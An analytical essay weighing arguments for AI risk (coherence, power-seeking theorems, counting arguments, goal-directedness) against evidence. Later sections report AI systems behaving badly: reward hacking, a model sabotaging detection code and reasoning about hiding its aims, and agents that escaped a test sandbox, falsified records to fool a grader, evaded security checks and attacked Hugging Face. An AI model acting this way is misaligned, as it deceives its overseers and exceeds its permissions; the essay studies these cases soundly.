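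Writers on AI wanted a reason to expect capable machines to satisfy the axioms, and they found one in the losses that inconsistent agents suffer. An agent might prefer tea to water, coffee to tea, and water to coffee, and be willing to pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with water, a trader can sell it tea, then coffee, then water again, leaving it with the drink it started with and three pennies less. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The coherence argument generalises from such cases. Any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and a sufficiently advanced agent would not follow them, so advanced agents will act as if they were maximising a utility function. Only a little more argument is needed to reach instrumental convergence.

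The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems cited for it and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

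Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the completeness axiom. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Quite possibly they would still have no preference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which no single scale of utility can represent.

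A gap could also leave the agent with something worse than it could have had, unless the agent follows a simple rule. Suppose it can have the egg now, or a later choice between the album and the same egg with a scratch on it. It might pass up the egg, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and then take the scratched egg, because it doesn't prefer the album to that either. The rule is never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after declining the egg, it takes the album. Thornley proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule protects it from every trap of this kind without ever making it act against a preference.

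His objection does not refute the penny-a-trade example. Agents with circular preferences do lose money, and a process that trains or selects agents for success may well remove those preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches roughly the same conclusion, that a system that is already somewhat goal-directed faces some pressure towards coherence but is not guaranteed to become coherent.

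We would learn less than it seems from even a guarantee that a system maximises a utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, based on the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. To predict that a machine will gather resources, we have to know that its utility function is about the state of the world, preferably a long way into the future, and the axioms don't establish this.

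### Why most rewards favour staying on

Turner, then a researcher at Oregon State University, and colleagues including Smith and Shah tried to give the prediction a firmer basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They studied the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state has a reward. They asked what the best policy would usually look like if one knew the layout of the states but not the rewards.

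A small case contains most of the idea. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one end state, or it can stay on and then go to any one of three rooms and remain there. Give each of the four end states a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Over a long enough time only the final reward matters, so the best policy heads for whichever end state has the highest. Each of the four is equally likely to be that one, and three of them require staying on, so the best policy stays on with probability 3/4. If staying on led to *n* rooms instead of three, the probability would be

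*n* / (*n* + 1)

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" without assuming that rewards are drawn at random. They take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it among the states. Rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be arranged across four states in 24 ways, of which six put the 10 on shutdown and the other 18 favour staying on. The general theorem extends to much larger environments. At least half of the arrangements favour the action that leads to more end states, provided that those end states include a copy of the ones available through the other action. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the figure for the original paper's toy environment from a half to three quarters. They suggest that in the video game *Pac-Man* perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

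The theorem's name comes from a definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, E is the average over possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state from which the agent can choose among three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

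The result is less alarming than the paper's title for two reasons. First, when γ is 0 the agent cares only about the next state, so it compares shutdown with the corridor outside the rooms and stays on only half the time. Short-sighted agents therefore have no special reason to resist shutdown. Second, "power" in this sense is often harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that the same reasoning suggests a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

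### From the theorem to a trained network

In the small case, an agent that picked one of the four end states at random would also stay on three times in four. The figure therefore comes from assuming that shutdown is no more likely than the other three end states to have a high or low reward, not from the agent's intelligence. That assumption may fairly describe our ignorance about an unknown machine, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may still be hard to specify rewards that avoid bad forms of power-seeking.

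Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, he will help, but swapping those values would make him rob her. Once blackmail and murder are added as options, most ways of assigning values to the options favour a crime. Yet we would not say he helped her only by luck, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. The dispute is over whether training resembles an upbringing or a random assignment of values, and the theorem contains no model of training.

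His other objection concerns how states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms, then 97 of the 100 end states are in Dreamland, and most reward functions favour going there. If this reasoning is sound, adding harmless states is an easy way to make machines safe. One could reply that an agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this abandons the method of counting states, because it depends on a judgement about which differences matter to the agent. Defenders can still say that the futures open to a real machine with money and a network connection differ in ways that matter for many goals. That seems right, but it is a claim about the world and about likely goals, which the theorem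 doesn't establish.

Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. To get from the first claim to the second, one has to show that an AI would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that nothing else it values would stop it. Turner and colleagues offer the step to disempowerment only as a conjecture, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

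Later work has tried to apply the theory to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result from optimal policies to "retargetable" decision-makers, a broad class whose choices can be redirected by changing a parameter such as the goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, uses this to extend the theory to learned policies. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered all the goals that would have earned the same rewards in training, and argued that an agent with a goal from that set would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises these results, warns that they don't establish how current models represent shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's version is the closest to Ngo and colleagues' worry, since training does fail to distinguish between some goals, but it still assumes that the agent has learned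 a goal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) assumes that an agent has a goal and examines whether it would seek power. He considers any agent that maximises expected utility, not just those in the reinforcement-learning setting. In his simplest sense of power, an agent gains power if it can bring about every lottery it could before and some others as well. Survival usually gives an agent more power, because a surviving agent can do nothing and so get the same result as if it were gone. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power in this sense.

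Real choices seldom offer more of everything, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict such an agent's choices in every case. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With ten outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An easily pleased agent, which gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0, has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, has an expected utility of 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. The two agents choose differently, though neither is seeking more power than the other.

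The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome it liked. Almost any goal would give such an agent a reason to seek that power, unless the attempt had serious drawbacks or the agent already expected to do well. What Tarsney's result implies in practice therefore depends a good deal on forecasts about the world. If even the strongest machine has many rivals, we can predict little from the fact that power is useful. His definition also allows one agent to have power without taking it from another, as when friends all have absolute power over pizza toppings because each would go along with anyone's choice.

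### Reward as a target or as a training signal

Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of the way people apply such theorems. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the assumption that a network trained on rewards will try to get reward, an assumption that makes the theorems look more relevant than they are. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If developers reward a robot for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward signal some other way.

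Turner does not expect training to produce such agents. When the robot eats pizza and gets a reward, the training program strengthens whatever computations led it to eat. Those might amount to a liking for pizza, or a habit of walking towards the smell of cheese. The reward shapes the network as a chisel shapes stone, but the network need not come to want the reward. A theorem about which policies are optimal for a reward function therefore doesn't automatically apply to a network trained with that reward.

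He later added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights according to the score without a separate model that predicts what actions will lead to. These include PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The limit matters because, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts, the writer Gwern Branwen holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. PlaNet, the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, fits his view because the trained system predicts reward and uses those predictions directly to choose its actions.

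Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a system want reward, but it doesn't rule that outcome out. A language model can learn from its training text that developers train models on scores, and "do whatever scores well" would have earned a full score on every training task, just as "do the task" would have. Which of the two a network learns depends on which is easier to learn from its starting point. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to a programming test has found an unintended way to score, but that alone doesn't show whether the score was its goal.

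### Counting the goals that training allows

If training doesn't distinguish between several goals, one way to estimate which kind a model has is to count the possible goals of each kind. The counting argument for deceptive alignment, which Joe Carlsmith set out in a 2023 report on scheming, does this and runs roughly as follows. A model that behaves well in training because it has the intended goal must have a fairly specific goal. A model that behaves well only to get through training could have almost any long-range goal, because whatever it wants later, it has the same reason to behave now. There are far more goals of the second kind, so a model that does well in training is probably deceptive.

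Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their point is easy to check with a small example. Take a task with 1,024 possible inputs, each of which has a yes-or-no answer, and let training cover 924 of them. The number of functions that fit the training data perfectly and do anything at all on the other 100 inputs is

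2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

Of the functions that fit the training data, exactly one gets every unseen answer right, and a typical one gets about half of them right. Networks regularly do much better on new inputs than the chance accuracy this count would predict, so training must favour some functions enormously over others, but counting the functions doesn't show which ones.

Turner had read a draft of their article when he wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), in which he describes the alignment field as "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". His claim is narrower than the title. He sees no good evidence that future language models will be an existential risk by themselves, without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. This does not rule out danger from people who do prompt them that way.

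The rejoinder is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. In the replies to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader objects that Evan Hubinger and others associated with the counting argument never endorsed counting functions. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, would count programs and weight them by simplicity. In the usual scheme, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

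Weighting by simplicity does rescue generalisation. In the same example, say the correct rule has a weight of 1. A program that follows the rule but makes an exception for one unseen input has to specify which of the 1,024 inputs it is, which takes ten more bits, so its weight is 1/1,024. There are 100 such programs, and fewer than 5,000 with two exceptions, each of which has a weight of less than one in a million. Adding up every possible set of exceptions gives

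(1 + 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.10

and the correct rule has 1/1.10, or about 91%, of the total. So a counting argument can respect the fact that networks generalise, and Belrose and Pope's comparison doesn't refute this version.

The argument's prediction about deception depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that the intended goal and each of 1,000 unintended ones are equally simple, and that a deceptive model needs *k* extra bits for the reasoning that it should behave until training ends. The deceptive models together then have 1,000/2^*k* times the weight of the honest one. If *k* is 8, deception has about 80% of the total weight. If *k* is 12, it has about 20%, so a difference of four bits makes deception unlikely instead of likely. Hubinger could answer that the intended goal is not simple, since human values take a lot of describing. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks keep their goals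 in a separate slot, as the calculation supposes, because a slot that can hold any goal wastes capacity if training only requires one. Nobody knows how closely gradient descent follows program length, either. The argument shows that deception isn't absurd, but we could already have concluded that from I. J. Good's network or Bostrom's ideal agent.

### How much goal-direction the danger needs

So far, "pursuing a goal" has covered everything from a thermostat to Bostrom's ideal agent. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that the case for danger shifts between these meanings. She divides the case into three steps and looks for gaps in it: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and such systems will probably get control of the future.

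A utility maximiser, at the far end of the range, searches for every opportunity to advance its goal. Her example is a thermostat that has become so good at keeping a room at 68 degrees that it upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire. Systems she calls weak pseudo-agents are near the other end. They make an outcome much more likely in familiar circumstances, but they don't look for new and unusual ways to achieve it. For example, a house-tidying robot could be built from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy very well without having anything in it that would push it to become more single-minded.

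| Step in the argument | Goal-direction it needs |
|---|---|
| Companies build goal-directed systems because they save labour | Weak |
| Systems revise themselves to become more coherent | Some at the start |
| Almost any goal is a reason to control everything | Strong, with long-range goals |
| A small error in a learned goal ruins the future | Strong |
| AI gradually comes to hold most power and resources | Weak may be enough |

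Grace accepts that systems that can take an objective and carry it out are commercially valuable. But most employers would rather hire someone who predictably follows the rules than someone who advances the company's interests by unforeseen means, and she expects buyers of AI to feel the same. If maximisers cause trouble whenever their goal is slightly wrong, companies have a commercial reason to build systems that stop well short of maximising. She wrote this in August 2022, and one of the futures she imagined, in which customers mostly want systems that transform inputs, already looks dated now that companies sell agents. Her distinction between carrying out an objective and maximising one has held up better, since a coding agent that works for hours on a task and then stops is useful to its owner without having goals for the wider world.

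The pressure towards coherence is also weaker than it sounds, because a system has to correct itself with whatever judgement it has. Grace imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and lowers their rank to equal that of pears, but its preferences are still circular.

In the middle rows of the table, the argument depends on a real maximiser that looks far ahead. Grace notes that someone who cares mainly about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no use for a plan to acquire resources. The row on small errors relies on Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile", meaning that without one component, such as boredom, the best future might be a single pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because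 a face without a nose looks terrible, yet an image generator trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A network that learned our values that well might be close enough, though she makes an exception for a deceptive network, whose real goal could be anything.

The last row does not depend on maximisers. If firms and ministries hand their decisions to systems that each do a narrow job competently, people could lose control without any system pursuing that outcome, much as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Someone who thinks that training yields only weak pseudo-agents has good grounds to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares, but that view alone is not a reason to stop worrying about loss of control.

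### Measuring preferences in current models

Researchers can now test some of these questions on actual networks. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The larger models had fewer circular preferences, and their choices among gambles came closer to maximizing expected utility. One unwelcome result was that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

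This is surprising if a language model is only a mixture of everyone who ever wrote anything, since a mixture of people with opposed tastes has no obvious reason to be consistent. But a forced choice can't by itself distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's gaps. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to sweeten one option slightly and see whether the choices shift. The format of the questions matters too. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that the cultural values models seemed to hold were highly unstable when the format changed. A model is unlikely to scheme to protect a preference that disappears when the options appear in a different layout.

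A model's stable answers may still have little to do with how it acts. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It refused and explained why. He takes this as a sign that such models won't pursue a badly worded goal to a disastrous end. The reply is evidence against the old picture of a machine too literal to understand what people meant. But it is a weak test of goals, because a model with nearly any goal could give the same reply, and GPT-4o only had to talk.

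Hägele and colleagues, whose work Farrell and Shalizi cite, looked at what models do when they fail. Their 2026 paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, separates errors that repeat from errors that vary. Imagine two controllers that are supposed to keep a room at 20 degrees. One always sets it to 24. The other sets it to 16 half the time and 24 the other half. The average squared error is 16 for both, but it breaks down differently:

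error = bias² + variance

The first controller's squared error is all bias (4² + 0), and the second's is all variance (0 + 16). The first behaves like a machine with the wrong goal, while the second has no consistent goal that would explain its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Incoherence grew with longer reasoning in all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

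That seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. The two may be compatible, since a person can have settled tastes and still manage a long project badly. If so, current models have something like preferences but are poor at organising their actions around them, which is closer to Grace's weak pseudo-agents than to a maximiser. Developers are trying to make agents reliable over long tasks, though, and an agent that finishes more of them will make fewer random errors. Its remaining errors could then be mostly consistent ones, even if there are fewer of them. Nobody has shown that current models carry a stable goal from one task to the next. *The Veto Variable*, published in September 2026, still treats it as an open empirical question whether they represent being shut down as undesirable.

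## Which predicted failures have been observed

A model with no stable goal could still fail in the ways writers on superintelligence expected. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reported finding no such failures in the record from 2023 to 2025. In his view, the argument from Good to Bostrom requires sustained recursive self-improvement (the feedback behind Good's intelligence explosion), autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is both lethal and intractable. Nobody had observed any of these by November 2025. Researchers had observed invented facts, biased answers, flattery of users and some difficulty with alignment, but El Louadi classed all of these as ordinary technical problems. He thought flattery was evidence against instrumental convergence, because it shows too much deference to people.

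He also wrote that sixty years without such failures call for a Bayesian update towards scepticism. The size of the update depends on how strongly the theory implied that they would have appeared by now. Suppose someone gave the theory a 30% chance of being true. If it implied a 90% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2025, the absence of one cuts that figure to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

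Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 30% chance of being right, and the argument implied only a 10% chance that the failure it predicts would have been seen by now. If no one has seen that failure, the reader's estimate should fall only slightly, from 30% to 28%. I. J. Good guessed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000, and the absence of one counts more heavily against his guess. But for most of the sixty years since then, no machine could write a long working program, so we can learn little from the fact that none redesigned itself.

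El Louadi accepted that his data did not rule out later acceleration. The events of 2026 are relevant to all three of his claims, though the evidence about misalignment goes back furthest.

### Rewards that favour the wrong answer

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment from about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

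It takes no scheming to produce this result. When developers train a language model on rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the original model gave to an answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *b* Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

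The first sum is the average reward. The second is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *b* is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, nobody could raise the total by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. That is true only if each answer has a weight of

*p*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*b*)

and dividing each weight by the sum of them all gives the new probabilities.

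Suppose the original model gives a good answer 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer 5 and the good one 0. With *b* = 1, the bad answer has a weight of 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 and the good one has a weight of 0.99. The trained model therefore gives the bad answer

1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) = 60%

of the time. With *b* = 0.5 the figure is 99.6%. A stronger penalty prevents this, and with *b* = 5 the bad answer stays below 3%. But the formula treats correct and mistaken rewards alike, so if the rare answer really had been better, the same penalty would have kept it below 3% too. Developers who want large improvements have to accept a weak penalty, which also amplifies the errors in their rewards.

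A hack may also be too rare at first for anyone to notice. If the original model gave the bad answer one time in a million, the trained model would give it about 2% of the time with *b* = 0.5, but 99.8% of the time with *b* = 0.25. Real training may not reach these figures, because it can only strengthen answers that the model happens to produce.

People in two separate traditions predicted reward hacking. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, as happened when Chinese officials doctored their growth figures. Bostrom's 2014 book describes machines that satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Because both traditions predicted reward hacking, its existence is weak evidence for Bostrom's wider theory. He also warned, more distinctively, that more capable systems would find more harmful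 ways to do it, and the record supports him. OpenAI reports that most hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that hacks have become more complex as its models have improved.

### Lessons that generalise badly

Training can go wrong even when every reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent tended to run past it to the far right, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

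The agents were small networks that played one game, and the result is now mostly of historical interest. Hubinger and others had described the possibility in 2019, before anyone demonstrated it so clearly, which makes this a correct prediction by people who worried about advanced AI. A statistician would also have expected trouble, since "reach the coin" and "go right" were perfectly confounded in the training data. Epic's sepsis tool failed for a similar reason when it relied on antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed. Confounding makes a predictor's predictions bad, but the alignment theorists added that it can leave an agent very competent at doing the wrong thing.

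Neither group predicted the result in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked the model open-ended questions on subjects other than programming, some of its answers recommended harmful acts or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% were misaligned.

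They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the apparent intention behind it made the difference. One explanation is that the model had learned from its pre-training text that people who secretly put flaws in other people's programs are often malicious in other ways. Gradient descent could then fit the new examples by making the whole assistant more like such a person.

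The result from Betley and colleagues is a poor match for the classical argument. Learning to write bad code would give Bostrom's ideal agent no reason to become hostile, and a deceptively aligned model would be unlikely to reveal its hostility when asked. The result fits better with Farrell and colleagues' view of a large model as a store of what people have written, including their worst characters. It is still a real alignment failure, and developers could cause it by accident. However, even the worst-affected model usually answered normally, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models that Betley and colleagues tried.

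In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for the same effect under conditions closer to ordinary training, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used and that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores on tests of other bad behaviour got worse. When the researchers asked it to help with work on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its real aims.

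This result is more troubling than Betley and colleagues' because nobody had shown the model an example of sabotage. Ordinary safety training with RLHF then made the model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned on some longer tasks with tools. A developer who tested only conversations could have thought the problem was solved, much as Ngo and colleagues feared. But the researchers had made cheating unusually likely by describing the cheats to the model and choosing tasks where the cheats would work.

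In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A change of wording should not have made so much difference if reward hacking led to sabotage by teaching the model to want reward at any cost, but it would if the model was learning what sort of assistant cheats.

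### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers arranged the conditions for all these experiments. But in July 2026 a misaligned group of agents harmed another company. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it for the assessment.

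OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents a problem each and intended to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible problems began looking for another way to pass, and one found a place where it could leave notes for others.

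Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By July 13 about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned work to one another and developed conventions for avoiding clashes. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private information in its systems.

The agents had worked out the hidden text early on without using the intended flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would inspect the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped the attack would show them how the grader worked so that they could fool it. ("Concluded" and "hoped" describe the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which may leave out some of what determined their actions.) In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest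 hour, 97 showed interest in getting access to the grader or information about it. OpenAI's grader did not inspect the record, so the agents could have submitted the text on the first day and received full marks.

Several details match the arguments about superintelligence. In the same sample, 66 agents were interested in shared infrastructure or login details that might be generally useful, and some coordinators pressed on with only a vague hope of finding something valuable. This is close to instrumental convergence. The agents also looked for a way round each obstacle, which fits Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy". Grace's weak pseudo-agents do not look for new and unusual ways to achieve an outcome, so by that standard these agents were more goal-directed than she thought machines needed to be.

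Other details fit the theory poorly. A simple reading of instrumental convergence predicts that each agent will protect itself, but many of these agents risked ending their own runs to help the others. The theory can accommodate this because survival is only a means to a goal, so an agent whose own attempt has failed loses little by giving up its run. But it didn't predict that agents with separate tasks would treat one another as colleagues. OpenAI had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks when it gave them tools for doing so, and it believes this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed cooperation. If so, the most striking part of the incident was bad generalisation, as in CoinRun but on a much larger scale.

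The investigators found many cases of deception, mostly aimed at automated systems. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent falsified the record of its own actions, usually as a small test of a way to fool the grader. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. They also knew they were going beyond their assigned task. Some refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but in most cases their doubts made little difference. No agent tried to alert a person. This behaviour is bad, but it differs from that of a policy that patiently deceives its trainers by cooperating until it is deployed.

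These findings are less reliable than the numbers make them appear. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the other model, an internal one that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

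El Louadi's claim that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness is hard to defend after July 2026. These agents identified the test they were taking, reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it, recognised that other agents were working nearby, and organised projects that lasted for days without human direction. But they were wrong about the grader, and they often got in one another's way. This awareness comes in degrees, as Ngo and colleagues had said of situational awareness. The agents' awareness was too limited for them to succeed, though it did let them do damage.

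Sheer numbers also made the incident more likely. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever find a way to communicate. If OpenAI runs 30,000 agents, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

and a single discovery is enough if the others can read the message. Any engineer who works with rare faults would recognise this calculation, which needs no theory of superintelligence. The calculation does assume that an agent which finds the message will join in. More than 90% of those active on the board during the attack did so, and explaining that takes more than large numbers.

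### Misalignment, negligence and extinction

OpenAI describes the incident partly as a failure of alignment. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. The reward formula may explain why impossible tasks were so harmful. If an honest attempt always scores 0 and a cheat sometimes scores 5, training favours the cheat. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. In the earlier example, if the honest answer also scored 5, both weights would rise by the same factor and the bad answer would stay at 1%, however weak the penalty was.

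In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

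A security specialist might instead blame OpenAI's security practices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping from test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's own account supports both. One of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not understand how important this was. OpenAI had also left out protections it gives customers. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

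OpenAI also says that its monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This claim is about the system as it was in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done less well. Still, ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of the harm, which is an important point in favour of Kapoor and Narayanan's view that such incidents are mainly security problems.

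Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford University, told Mounk that it was "completely false" to say that the agents broke out. He thinks OpenAI built a bad test environment and that the frightening story diverts attention from "incompetence and negligence". He compares switching off a model's safety controls to cutting a car's brake line and seeing what happens. He also argues that a thousand agents are less alarming than they sound, because they are one program running many times. He considers the risk of extinction from AI comparable to the risk from an alien landing.

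Kaplan is right that careless people made the incident possible, but his comparison with the car leaves out much of what happened. A car without brakes keeps rolling in the direction it was already going, whereas these agents searched for an exit. A conventional program in the same badly secured environment would have stayed there. Negligence made it possible for the agents to get out, but something about their training has to explain why they tried. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, but copies with different tasks and information made different choices, including refusing to take part, so counting them as one program hides how they influenced one another.

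Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, also saw less malice than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This supports Kaplan's view if the fear is that machines will be malicious, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice.

Kaplan's conclusion about extinction is stronger than his account of the incident. The attack is good evidence that trained agents will sometimes seek access and resources that nobody offered them, which is part of the argument's fourth premise. It is much weaker evidence for the sixth, that people who resist such agents will lose. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19. The agents were also only trying to pass a test, and none of the evidence suggests that they would have had any use for the world's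 resources after passing it. Someone who thought extinction unlikely in June could reasonably still have thought so in August, while being much more worried about another attack.

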